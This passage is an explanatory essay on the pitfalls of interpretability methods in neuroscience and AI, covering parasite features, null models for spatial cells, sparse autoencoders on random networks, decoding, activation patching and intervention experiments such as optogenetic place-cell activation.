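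This also gives a reason to prefer linear maps. Each unit adds up weighted inputs, so the next layer can easily use anything a weighted sum can pick out. If finding a variable requires an eight-layer network, the model itself may have no way to use it. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues admit they are inclined to trust the linear result but can't formally justify doing so.

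In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to Méloux and colleagues by asking the easier question of whether two networks use the same method, whatever it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they find no difference, the networks probably share a method.

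They tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count the numbers. They used 100 networks for each algorithm, and networks with the same algorithm got high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. On this task, the average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

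Someone who has understood a small model could use this test to find out whether a larger one works the same way. The test also makes the long lists of rival interpretations less alarming if many of them turn out to be equivalent. But it doesn't reveal what the shared method is, and it compares activations by linear similarity, which assumes that linear maps are the right ones.

### Linear maps can be fooled too

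In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can find an algorithm that a network doesn't use. They made up a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the man is" but "the woman are"). They then looked for this rule in Pythia-1b, a language model that gets such verbs right.

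A made-up case with two activations shows how a map can find it. Suppose the first activation is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the network never uses it to choose a verb. Negative values of the second activation lead to "is", and positive values lead to "are". Both subjects are singular, so the second activation is −1 for both. If we copy the first activation from "woman" to "man", the network still answers "is".

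The map could instead describe each subject by its first activation and by the second minus the first. "Man" becomes −1 and 0, and "woman" becomes 1 and −2. Copying the first number from "woman" to "man" gives 1 and 0. We add these two numbers to recover the second activation, which is now 1 + 0 = 1. The network then answers "are", so changing the subject's gender appears to change the verb. The map created this connection by combining two activations that are unrelated in the network.

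Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They proved that an invertible linear map can always make such a connection if one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They also proved a version for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1b, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation had strong effects on the verb.

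The team also found a parasite feature in an algorithm that was more plausible than the rule about gender. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Other researchers had suggested that language models might also carry a one, but rotations had not revealed this step in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. The slightly more flexible map did. Copying the supposed carry from 18 + 11, where there is none, into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the algorithm requires.

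However, when the team removed the two directions that the map had used, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that the model hardly needed them, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. More tellingly, the team could use the same signal, whether the ones digits add up to more than 9, to change answers by amounts other than 10, whereas a real carry always adds exactly 10.

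## Comparing with a system that lacks the function

Sutter and colleagues tried their most flexible maps on untrained networks and found algorithms that the networks could not have learned, which showed how little those maps proved. Neuroscientists can take the same precaution. If they think a cell's firing pattern shows that the cell helps a rat navigate, they can look for the same pattern in a system that doesn't navigate, called a *null model*. If the null model has the pattern too, the pattern alone is poor evidence that the cell helps with navigation.

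### Spatial cells and their scores

Besides place cells, the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex contain several other types of cell whose firing depends on where a rat is or which way it is facing. A *head-direction cell* fires when the rat faces a particular direction, wherever it is standing, and a *border cell* fires near a wall. A *grid cell* fires at many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor.

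Neuroscientists often rate place cells by a *spatial information* score, which Skaggs and colleagues proposed in the early 1990s:

I = Σ pᵢ (λᵢ/λ) log₂(λᵢ/λ)

Here pᵢ is the share of time the rat spends at location i, λᵢ is the cell's firing rate there, and λ is the cell's overall average rate. Suppose a rat spends equal time in four corners, and a cell fires 8 times a second in one of them and never in the others. The average rate is 2, so the first corner contributes ¼ × 4 × log₂ 4 = 2, and the others contribute nothing. The score is 2 bits per spike, the amount needed to identify one of four corners. A cell with rates of 4, 2, 1 and 1 has the same average rate but scores 0.25.

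If the first corner has a smell found nowhere else in the box, a cell that responds to the smell also scores 2 bits, since the formula contains only firing rates and times. Smell is also a serious alternative explanation in research on navigation. *Philosophical Dimensions of the Morris Water Maze* (Dopkins, 2023) describes a standard test in which rats learn to swim to a platform hidden in cloudy water. O'Keefe and Nadel thought the rats used a cognitive map, but other researchers proposed in 1992 that the rats follow an odour trail left during training.

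Chance can also produce a high score. A cell that fires at random, and only once during the recording, scores the full 2 bits because all its firing is in one corner. With two random spikes, the average score is still 1.25 bits. Researchers usually guard against this by repeatedly shifting the spike times relative to the rat's path and recalculating the score. If the real score is no higher than most of the shifted ones, they don't count the cell as spatial. This test doesn't rule out smell as the cause, because a cell that responds to a smell in one corner does fire there more than elsewhere. To rule that out, researchers need a null model that receives information about its surroundings but has nothing to do with navigation.

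### Place cells in an object-recognition network

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, used networks that recognise objects in photographs. They built a virtual laboratory with a square area in the middle and took pictures from 289 locations in the square, facing 24 directions at each. They fed these 6,936 views to several networks, including VGG-16 (an older image network) and a vision transformer. They tested each network after training on photographs and also with random weights. None of the networks had learned anything about navigation, and they received each view separately, with no record of how the camera had moved.

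The team then tried *decoding*, predicting an outside variable from internal activity with a statistical model that the researcher fits. They fitted a linear regression to the activations for views from some of the locations, and used it to predict position, heading and distance to the nearest wall at the others. When they used 30% of the locations for fitting, the predictions were much better than guessing, even for the untrained networks. This is because the view changes gradually as the camera moves, and random weights scramble the picture without removing all the differences between views.

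Many units in VGG-16 also met criteria neuroscientists use for place, head-direction and border cells, and most of these met more than one. To test whether decoding depended on them, Luo and colleagues removed the units that scored highest on each criterion and refitted the regression. The predictions hardly got worse, even when they removed a large proportion, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units the regression had relied on most did more damage, though some decoding was still possible.

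A simple calculation shows why such a result is unsurprising. Suppose that 400 units each estimate the camera's position with a typical error of 100 centimetres, and that their errors are independent. Averaging the estimates divides the error by √400, or 20, which leaves 5 centimetres. Removing 100 of the units raises the error only to 5.8 centimetres. No single unit is needed, even though each one helps make the average more accurate.

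Luo and colleagues conclude that spatial cells are inevitable in complex systems and superfluous to spatial cognition. The second claim goes well beyond the experiment. They fitted a new regression each time they removed cells, so they showed only that an experimenter could still find the information elsewhere in the network. A brain area that already depended on particular cells might not adjust so easily to losing them.

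### What the reviewers said

eLife published the unrevised version of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* in August 2024. The journal judged the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. The three anonymous reviewers raised several objections, the most damaging of which is that the units don't behave much like the brain's cells.

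Most of the network's place units also depended on which way the camera was facing, so they may have been responding to a particular view. Many place cells in the brain, by contrast, fire whichever way the animal faces. The units classified as border cells seemed to respond to a wall seen from one angle. Real head-direction cells barely depend on position. When an experimenter moves a prominent landmark, the cells' preferred directions all rotate together, including those that point away from the landmark, which would not happen in a collection of separate visual detectors.

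Real spatial cells also keep working in the dark. A network that receives only black images responds identically everywhere, so none of its units could pass this test. The reviewers also suspected that the virtual room had unusually distinctive walls, and noted that rats see less well than these networks. They pointed out that the analysis included no grid cells, and that reading a position from a network's activity isn't navigating. To show that navigation doesn't need spatial cells, someone would have to build a network that navigates and then remove its spatial cells.

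The team used positions to train only the regression, and the networks' weights stayed fixed. A reviewer therefore seems to be mistaken in objecting that the team had in effect turned the networks into navigation systems by training them on spatial errors.

Another reviewer defended the names. "Place cell" describes a cell that fires in certain places, and researchers who use the term still disagree about whether such cells serve navigation, memory or both. On this reading, the name doesn't imply any function that a null model could refute. This defense is fair to careful users of the term, but Luo and colleagues objected to a different use, in which someone asks how animals know where they are and accepts "place cells" as the answer.

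In their reply, the authors say they never meant to model the brain. They offer the networks as a null hypothesis that researchers should test before giving a new cell type a special role. They also planned to vary the room and blur the images to match a rat's eyesight.

This is a good defence of the method, but it also limits what the experiment can show. Suppose that 60% of cells in a navigation system meet some criterion for place cells, and so do 50% of units in an object-recognition network. If a cell is equally likely to come from either system, learning that it meets the criterion raises the probability that it comes from the navigation system only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. The criterion is almost useless for telling the two apart. But the probability has still risen, so the match with the null model isn't evidence against the cell playing a part in navigation. Other evidence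 could still settle the matter, such as the cell's behaviour in the dark or what the animal does when experimenters activate the cell artificially. One reviewer made the related point that someone has to show that the brain's cells do no better than the null model, not just that a null model exists.

### Why grid cells are a harder test

Grid cells show how a null model can test a claim about function. Many neuroscientists think that these cells serve *path integration*, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews theories of why the brain would use a hexagonal firing pattern for this. Some of these theories leave out path integration and assume only that the cells record position efficiently. Models based on them can produce hexagonal patterns, so the hexagons alone don't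 show that the cells track movement.

But grid cells also come in groups, called modules, in which every cell has the same pattern, shifted by a different amount but not rotated. Dorrell and Whittington argue that the models without path integration fail to reproduce this. A one-dimensional example shows why the shifts would help with path integration. In a corridor marked off every 10 centimetres, three cells could take turns firing, with A at the first mark, B at the second, C at the third and A again at the fourth. Each 10-centimetre step forward would move the activity from A to B, from B to C or from C to A, and this rule would work along the whole corridor. If each cell fired at irregular places, which cell fired next would depend on exactly where the rat was.

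Three cells can't distinguish the first mark from the fourth. If a second module has four cells that take turns in the same way, the combination of active cells repeats only after 12 marks. The seven cells can then distinguish 12 marks, while a rat would need 12 place cells to do the same if each fired at a single mark.

The argument is incomplete, because a system that performs path integration needn't contain grid cells. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained on path integration almost always learn it but almost never develop grid-like patterns. Dorrell and Whittington think the patterns require further conditions, including a limit on how much the cells fire and a requirement to encode position very precisely. eLife's editors thought Dorrell and Whittington's review sometimes overstated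 how firmly the evidence ties grid cells to path integration. Still, the comparison with models that only record position has shown researchers which feature of the cells to examine, whereas place-like firing in an object-recognition network gives them much less guidance.

### Random labels for probes

AI researchers had adopted a similar precaution some years earlier for *probes*, which are models fitted to a network's activations. A typical probe predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb from a language model's activations. If it succeeds, the language model may already have distinguished nouns from verbs, or the probe may have learned to do so from the examples it was fitted to.

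In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested fitting the same probe to random labels, with each word keeping its label wherever it appears. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. Suppose a probe gets 97% of the grammatical labels right and 92% of the random ones. The difference, which they call *selectivity*, is only 5 points, so the 97% is weak evidence about the language model. A simpler probe that gets 96% and 70% provides better evidence, despite its slightly lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that several popular probes had low selectivity.

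Control tasks test whether a probe is accurate because it has learned the task itself, but a probe with high selectivity can still pick up information that the network never uses. Control tasks also don't show which information came from training, since an untrained network may preserve a lot about its input too. To find that out, researchers have to randomise the network's weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

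Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for *features*, directions or patterns in the model's activity that they treat as meaningful. To find them, they often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations from a small number of components. Its *encoder* turns the activations into a long list of numbers called *latents*, nearly all of which are zero. Its *decoder* has a direction for each latent, multiplies each direction by its latent, and adds up the results.

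For example, suppose two units have activations of 3 and 4, and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder could rebuild the activations from the first two directions, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or from the third alone, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Training favours the second way because it needs only one latent. Researchers hope that the directions that rebuild the activations with few latents are the ones the language model itself uses.

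Researchers then collect the texts that activate a latent most strongly and ask another language model to describe what the texts have in common. To score the description, they can give a language model only the description and some new passages with certain words marked, and ask whether the marked words activated the latent. A high score seems to show that the latent stands for something a person can understand.

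Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared the trained models with three kinds of random model:

- Pythia's original weights from before training
- new random weights throughout, matched in average and spread to the trained ones
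- new random weights everywhere except in the parts that turn words into numbers and back

They trained a separate autoencoder on each layer they studied. Each autoencoder usually had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations, and 32 latents could be active at once. They picked 100 latents at random from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by the area under a curve, where an area of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and an area of 1 to perfect answers.

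In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also often similar. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest model. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each word's numbers with new random ones every time the word appeared. The descriptions then scored close to chance, which shows that the test can produce low scores.

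The likely explanation starts with the text, which already consists of a few meaningful things at a time because most words are rare and each has a meaning. A random network scrambles the numbers for "small" in much the same way whenever the word appears, so an autoencoder can find the resulting direction. Heap and colleagues showed in simple simulations that random networks can preserve this structure and perhaps strengthen it, but they don't claim to know which effect matters more.

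Their examples make the difference from a trained model easier to see. In an untrained network, one latent responded to the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, essays or vehicle documents. In another random network, a latent responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model that wrote the descriptions attributed this to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although the examples shared only the letters "Stark".

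To measure this difference, the team calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. A latent that responds to one word has a spread of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has a spread of 3 bits. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions well, so Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The average score doesn't reveal these latents, because a latent for "Stark" can score as highly as one for an abstract idea.

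### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder's directions, which largely determine what activates each latent. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change during training, only up to a limit.

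They tested how much of the variation in the activations each autoencoder could rebuild, and how well a single latent could predict things such as the topic of a news story. They also tried editing facts. For example, they would replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", hoping that the language model would now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The table gives the scores for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

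| Random part of the autoencoder | Variation rebuilt | Prediction from one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder, with limited changes allowed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder, fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder, fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of latents scored about 0.88 when the decoder could change only a little, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The large number of latents may explain some of the successes. This autoencoder has 73,728, so if one random latent in 10,000 happened to respond more to sports news than to other news, there would be about seven to choose from.

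The match was less close than the paper's summary suggests, because the summary compares the ordinary autoencoder with whichever random version did best on each test. No single random version did as well on all of them. Fixing the decoder completely greatly lowered the score on the editing test, and the version that did best on that test was the least random of the three. Its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, so a direction could become a mixture of 0.8 parts its starting point and 0.6 parts a useful direction it has learned. Its similarity to the useful direction would then be 0.6, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version can therefore still learn a lot, which makes it a poor example of a system that lacks the function.

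The ordinary autoencoders also did better in repeated runs than the summary suggests. Across three layers in two language models, with only three runs of each version, they were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on prediction and 20 of 30 on editing. They did better in all 30 comparisons on rebuilding the activations.

Rebuilding the activations well is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data made by combining 3,200 known directions, about 20 at a time. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for about two thirds of the variation, yet one of them found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type found nearly all of them. When the team made some directions much rarer than others, as features in real language models seem to be, even the best type found only 43%. The others found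 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common directions.

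## Intervening to find out whether the information is used

Comparing a brain or a network with a null model helps researchers discard patterns they would have found anyway. But a pattern can pass that comparison and still make no difference to what the system does. A speedometer's needle predicts a car's speed almost perfectly, yet bending it won't slow the car down. Sander van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, uses the needle to show that people can make accurate predictions without understanding how a car drives. To find out whether a system uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the system's behavior changes.

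### The decoder's dictum

Many brain-imaging studies only test prediction. A functional MRI scanner tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue (voxels), and researchers train a decoder to predict from the pattern across voxels which of two pictures a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the *decoder's dictum*, their name for the further inference that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it.

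The dictum has a reasonable basis. Most decoders are linear, and nerve cells, like units in artificial networks, roughly add up weighted inputs, so the next brain area could presumably use whatever a linear decoder finds. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a decoder will use any difference between the two conditions, whether or not the brain does.

In the primary visual cortex, or V1, cells that prefer the same line orientation are grouped in columns. Decoders can identify the orientation of lines in a picture from V1 activity, even though voxels are too coarse to separate the columns. Researchers disagree about why this works. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more columns for one orientation than for others. The decoder may instead be detecting a large-scale unevenness in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the picture's edges. V1 does represent orientation, so the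 dictum gives the right answer here, but possibly for the wrong reason.

Decoding accuracy is misleading for motion. Most cells in an area called V5 respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, yet in one study decoders were right 86% of the time with V1 and only 65% with V5. Failing to decode something is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Single cells in some of a macaque's face areas clearly distinguish one face from another, but a decoder working from scans of the same areas could not.

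Connecting decoding with behaviour helps to show whether the brain uses the decoded information. Williams and colleagues scanned people who were judging shapes, and could decode the shapes' categories from several visual areas. One of these, the lateral occipital cortex, allowed decoding only when the person had answered correctly, which suggests that the answer depended on that area. Ritchie and colleagues think even this isn't enough, because activity in one area can correlate with information that the brain takes from another. They recommend testing decoders against a psychological theory. For example, a standard theory of decision-making implies that people respond faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two categories. People did respond faster to pictures whose brain patterns lay further from a decoder's boundary.

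Neuroscientists often accept a stricter standard when they define their terms. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) write that a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey information about that thing to other regions, which use the information to produce successful behaviour. In 2013, Kriegeskorte and another co-author counted a property as explicitly represented if it could be read out from a linear combination of neurons' activities.

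### Harding's tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns the stricter standard into a procedure for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the text, such as whether a noun is singular, if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

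A successful probe shows that the information is there. To test whether the system uses it, a researcher reduces the information and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to complete "The man with the children ... at us", and a probe estimates a 90% probability that the subject is singular. The researcher changes the activations until the probe's estimate falls to 50%. If the model relied on this information, it should now assign about the same probability to "wave" as to "waves".

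The intervention must change the model's output in the expected way. If the output moves from 99% "is" and 1% "are" to 50% each, the model has lost information about grammatical number. If it moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the answer may be worse, but the intervention has probably damaged information about tense. Harding therefore requires the intervention to leave probes for other properties nearly unaffected. The intervention must also make every plausible probe for number less certain, because nobody knows which probe most resembles what the later layers do.

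Harding uses the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to illustrate how a model can get a property wrong. Suppose a model classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher can change the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the suspicion was probably right.

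No experiment can try every probe or control for every other property, and Harding presents the tests as an ideal that experiments approach. *Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes similar conditions but drops the one about misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. The misrepresentation test seems worth keeping even if it isn't part of the definition, because it requires a researcher to predict which of the model's errors a particular change will repair, and a researcher with a wrong description is unlikely to get that right by luck.

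### Mice that licked too early

An experiment on place cells comes close to Harding's test of whether information is used. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), Robinson, Descamps and colleagues trained mice to run on a wheel through a two-metre virtual corridor. To get sugar water, a mouse had to wait for three seconds and lick at least three times in a reward zone that began at 160 centimetres. It failed if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the back wall.

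The team had given neurons in the hippocampus one protein that glows when a cell is active and another that makes the cell fire under laser light. In each session they recorded about 600 neurons for 15 minutes and identified the place cells, about 140 on average. They then chose one group of cells and activated it for about a second whenever the mouse reached the 105-centimetre mark, well before the reward.

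When the team activated cells that normally fire in the reward zone, the mice licked more in the middle of the corridor (12 sessions with 8 mice, p = 0.0098). On average, only about 15 of these cells responded to the laser. Licking did not increase when the team activated cells that normally fire at the start of the corridor, or cells that weren't place cells, even though more neurons responded when the team targeted the non-place cells. Seven mice had sessions with both reward-zone and start-zone cells. The p-value for that comparison was 0.016, the lowest possible with seven animals on the test the team used, so the difference must have gone the same way in all seven.

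Activating the start-zone cells, by contrast, led the mice to spend more time beyond the reward zone than before, as one would expect if they thought they were further back than they were. On some trials, though, they stopped in the right place but did not lick in time, which is harder to interpret.

This largely answers the objection that "spatial" is only the experimenter's word. The team sorted the cells purely by where they fired, and the sorting predicted what the mice would do when those cells fired somewhere else. Something in the mouse therefore responds differently to the two groups. Luo, Mok and Love's object-recognition networks could not provide this kind of evidence because they did not navigate. The laser usually produced less activity in a cell than the cell shows naturally, so the effect didn't depend on extreme firing.

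The experiment doesn't establish that the cells signal only position. The mice always saw the same scenery, slowed down, licked and got sugar in the same place, so the reward-zone cells might signal that sugar is available or that it is time to lick. Robinson and colleagues estimate that only one or two of the activated cells were of the rare type that signals reward alone, but this doesn't rule out cells that respond to a combination of place and reward. In *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, Ormond and O'Keefe (2022) found that rats' place cells also respond to direction. Each cell's preferred directions point towards some location, and these locations cluster near the rat's goal and shift when the goal moves. To separate these possibilities, researchers could move the sugar, let the mice learn the new spot, and then activate the old reward-zone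 cells. If the cells signal only position, the mice should no longer lick.

### Removing, copying and adding activity

In an artificial network, researchers can intervene on any activation they like, and they mostly do it in three ways.

*Ablation* removes part of the activity. A researcher chooses a unit or direction, replaces its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs, runs the network again and compares the results. The choice of replacement can change the result. If a unit's activation is always 5 and later layers depend on that, setting it to 0 will disrupt them even though a constant carries no information, whereas setting it to its average will change nothing. An ablation that has little effect is also ambiguous, as it was with the parasite feature for addition, because another part may have taken over.

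*Activation patching* copies activity from the network's run on one input into its run on another, as in the tests of causal abstraction. The copied values at least occur in the network, but may never occur alongside the rest of the activity in the second run.

*Steering* adds activity. A researcher might average a model's activations over friendly reviews and over hostile ones, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the resulting direction while the model writes. If its reviews become friendlier, the direction can affect their tone. But the model may not use the direction this way in ordinary writing, especially if the added amount is larger than any that occurs naturally. Some researchers train the direction instead of calculating it from averages. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), Bao and colleagues argued in 2026 that training a direction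 to make the desired output as probable as possible tends to overfit, and proposed training it to match the outputs of an ordinary run instead.

### Effects through a silent pathway

Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can find a signal where the network doesn't use one. A network like theirs has three units. The first and third copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, and the first unit isn't connected to the output. The table shows what happens when we run the network on the input 1 and copy in activity from a run on the input 5.

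| What we copy | The three units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The sum of the first two, keeping their difference | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| The difference between the first two, keeping their sum | 3, −2, 1 | −3 |
| The sum of the first two, and the third unit | 3, 2, 5 | 9 |
| All three units | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |

Copying the sum of the first two units changes the output to 5, just as copying the third unit does, even though the network doesn't normally read its input from that sum. The first unit varies with the input but affects nothing, while the second could affect the output but normally stays constant. Copying their sum sets the second unit to 2, a value it never otherwise has, which activates a normally inactive pathway.

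Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. One is to patch only the part of the direction that is connected to the output, here the second unit. That unit is at 0 in both runs, so copying its value changes nothing, which shows that the original effect was an illusion. The other is to compare how much the connected and disconnected parts vary over ordinary inputs. If the connected part hardly varies, the network is probably not using it.

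They attributed one result in a language model to a pathway of this kind, and Wu and colleagues disputed that interpretation in 2024. The general worry remains, though. Grant and colleagues reported in 2026 that interventions can push a network's activity outside its normal range and activate hidden pathways. The second unit in the tiny network is silent by design, but researchers studying a real network know only that a pathway was silent on the inputs they tried, and it may be active on others.

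Tanyel and Ayvaz examine a related puzzle. In the table, copying the sum and the third unit together raises the output by 8, but copying everything raises it by only 4. Published results often show the same pattern. On the CausalGym benchmark, directions found by distributed alignment search typically score two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Researchers have taken such scores as a sign that the method has isolated a concept especially well.

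Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the table, the sum contributes 4, the difference −4 and the third unit 4, for a total of 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have an opposing effect. In one test, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, read a film review and chose between "terrible" and "great". A single learned direction in its final state moved the answer three times as far as switching the review did. Such directions are usually trained to make the new answer as likely as possible. When the team instead trained them to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. They recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole state, which involves no training.

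### The Donkey Kong transistor

An intervention can avoid all these faults and still lead to a bad explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers understand the chip completely, and a simulation reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain with three behaviours: starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

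Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three video games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and another 200 stopped two. For 186 transistors, only one game failed. A neuroscientist who got a similar result from a brain might conclude that some parts were specialized for Donkey Kong.

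The experiment shows that without this transistor, Donkey Kong doesn't start and the other two games do. But the name "Donkey Kong" only describes which game was running when the chip failed, and leaves out what the transistor does. The transistors perform simple operations, for instance as parts of circuits that add numbers. Suppose one belongs to a circuit for subtraction, and only Donkey Kong subtracts anything before its first picture. Its name would then imply that a fourth game could start without it, which would be false for any game that subtracts early on. The count of 186 also depends on the choice of games. If Jonas and Kording had left out Pitfall, every transistor that stops Pitfall and one other game would have looked specific to that other game.

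Other methods from neuroscience did little better:

- Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of those shown had a direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in parts of the chip had rhythms like those of brain regions, which were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical method for finding which regions influence others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (both of which store numbers). In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.

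Jonas and Kording admit that a brain is not a microprocessor. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and typically have far more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the chip. They answer that most of these differences should make the chip *easier* to understand. This is a good answer about complexity, but the chip is also a general-purpose machine, which makes the search for specialised parts hopeless. The same transistors run Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, and the games differ in the instructions stored in memory. Brains have no obvious division between program and machine, and some of their areas do seem to specialise. The experiment therefore shows that a part may have a general job even when damage to it stops only one behaviour, but not that removing parts of a brain is uninformative.

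Jonas and Kording accept that disabling a larger part, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour. They also think they would have learned more if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. To do the same with brains, neuroscientists would need tasks that require only one kind of computation, and these are very hard to devise. Van Bree makes the broader point that proving a causal link between a brain area and an ability narrows down where a mechanism is but doesn't describe how it works.

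### Stories written for a brain region

Trying more games is the obvious way to expose a Donkey Kong transistor. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* (2026) describes a similar test that the company developed with three American universities for brain regions. Models built on language models can predict how each small patch of a person's cortex will respond to a story, but they contain millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The method, *generative causal testing*, finds the phrases that such a model predicts will produce the strongest response in a patch. A language model then summarizes those phrases in a label such as "food preparation".

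To test the label, researchers have a language model write new stories with paragraphs about food preparation, then present the stories to people in a scanner. The label passes if the patch responds significantly more to those paragraphs than to other text. The stories reliably activated their target regions in all three participants. The labels did best where the original predictions had been most stable.

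A label can pass this test and still be too broad. Three neighbouring regions all respond to places, and stories written for one of them at first also activated the others. The team then had stories written to activate one region but not its neighbours. These showed that one of the three, the retrosplenial cortex, responds more to the names of particular places, such as Tokyo, than to locations in general. The team also used this method to find small patches in the prefrontal cortex that respond to dialogue, to clock times or to measurements like "50 feet".

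Microsoft Research calls this a genuine causal test, and the label does lead to a prediction that could fail. But the team intervened on the stories, not the brain. The results show that place names cause activity in the retrosplenial cortex, which would satisfy Harding's condition about information. They don't show that the rest of the brain uses this activity to understand the story. To show that, someone would have to disturb the region and find that people then had particular trouble with names like Tokyo.

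## Replacing the verb with parts and operations

When Robinson and colleagues activated about fifteen reward-zone cells, their mice licked for sugar too early. Something in a mouse's brain therefore uses those cells. But we still have only a verb, such as "processes" or "reads", for what happens between the firing and the licking. Before trying to replace that verb, we need to know what would count as a replacement.

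Many philosophers of neuroscience take their answer from *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things such as proteins, and activities are what they do, such as bind, bend or open. A complete description leaves no gaps between start and finish. If a scientist writes A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for an activity that someone can specify.

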